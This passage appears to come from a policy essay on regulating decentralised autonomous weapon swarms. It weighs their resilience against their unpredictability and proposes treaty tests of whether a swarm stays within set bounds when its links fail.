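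Decentralised swarms tend to be more resilient but less predictable, so a ban on unpredictable weapons could apply first to some of the swarms that best withstand jamming. Armed forces would have strong reasons to resist such a ban, but these may also be the swarms that a commander is least able to correct. A treaty could require states to show that a swarm stays within a stated area, time and set of actions when its links fail, without requiring them to predict every robot's path. Negotiators would still have to agree on how many test failures to tolerate.
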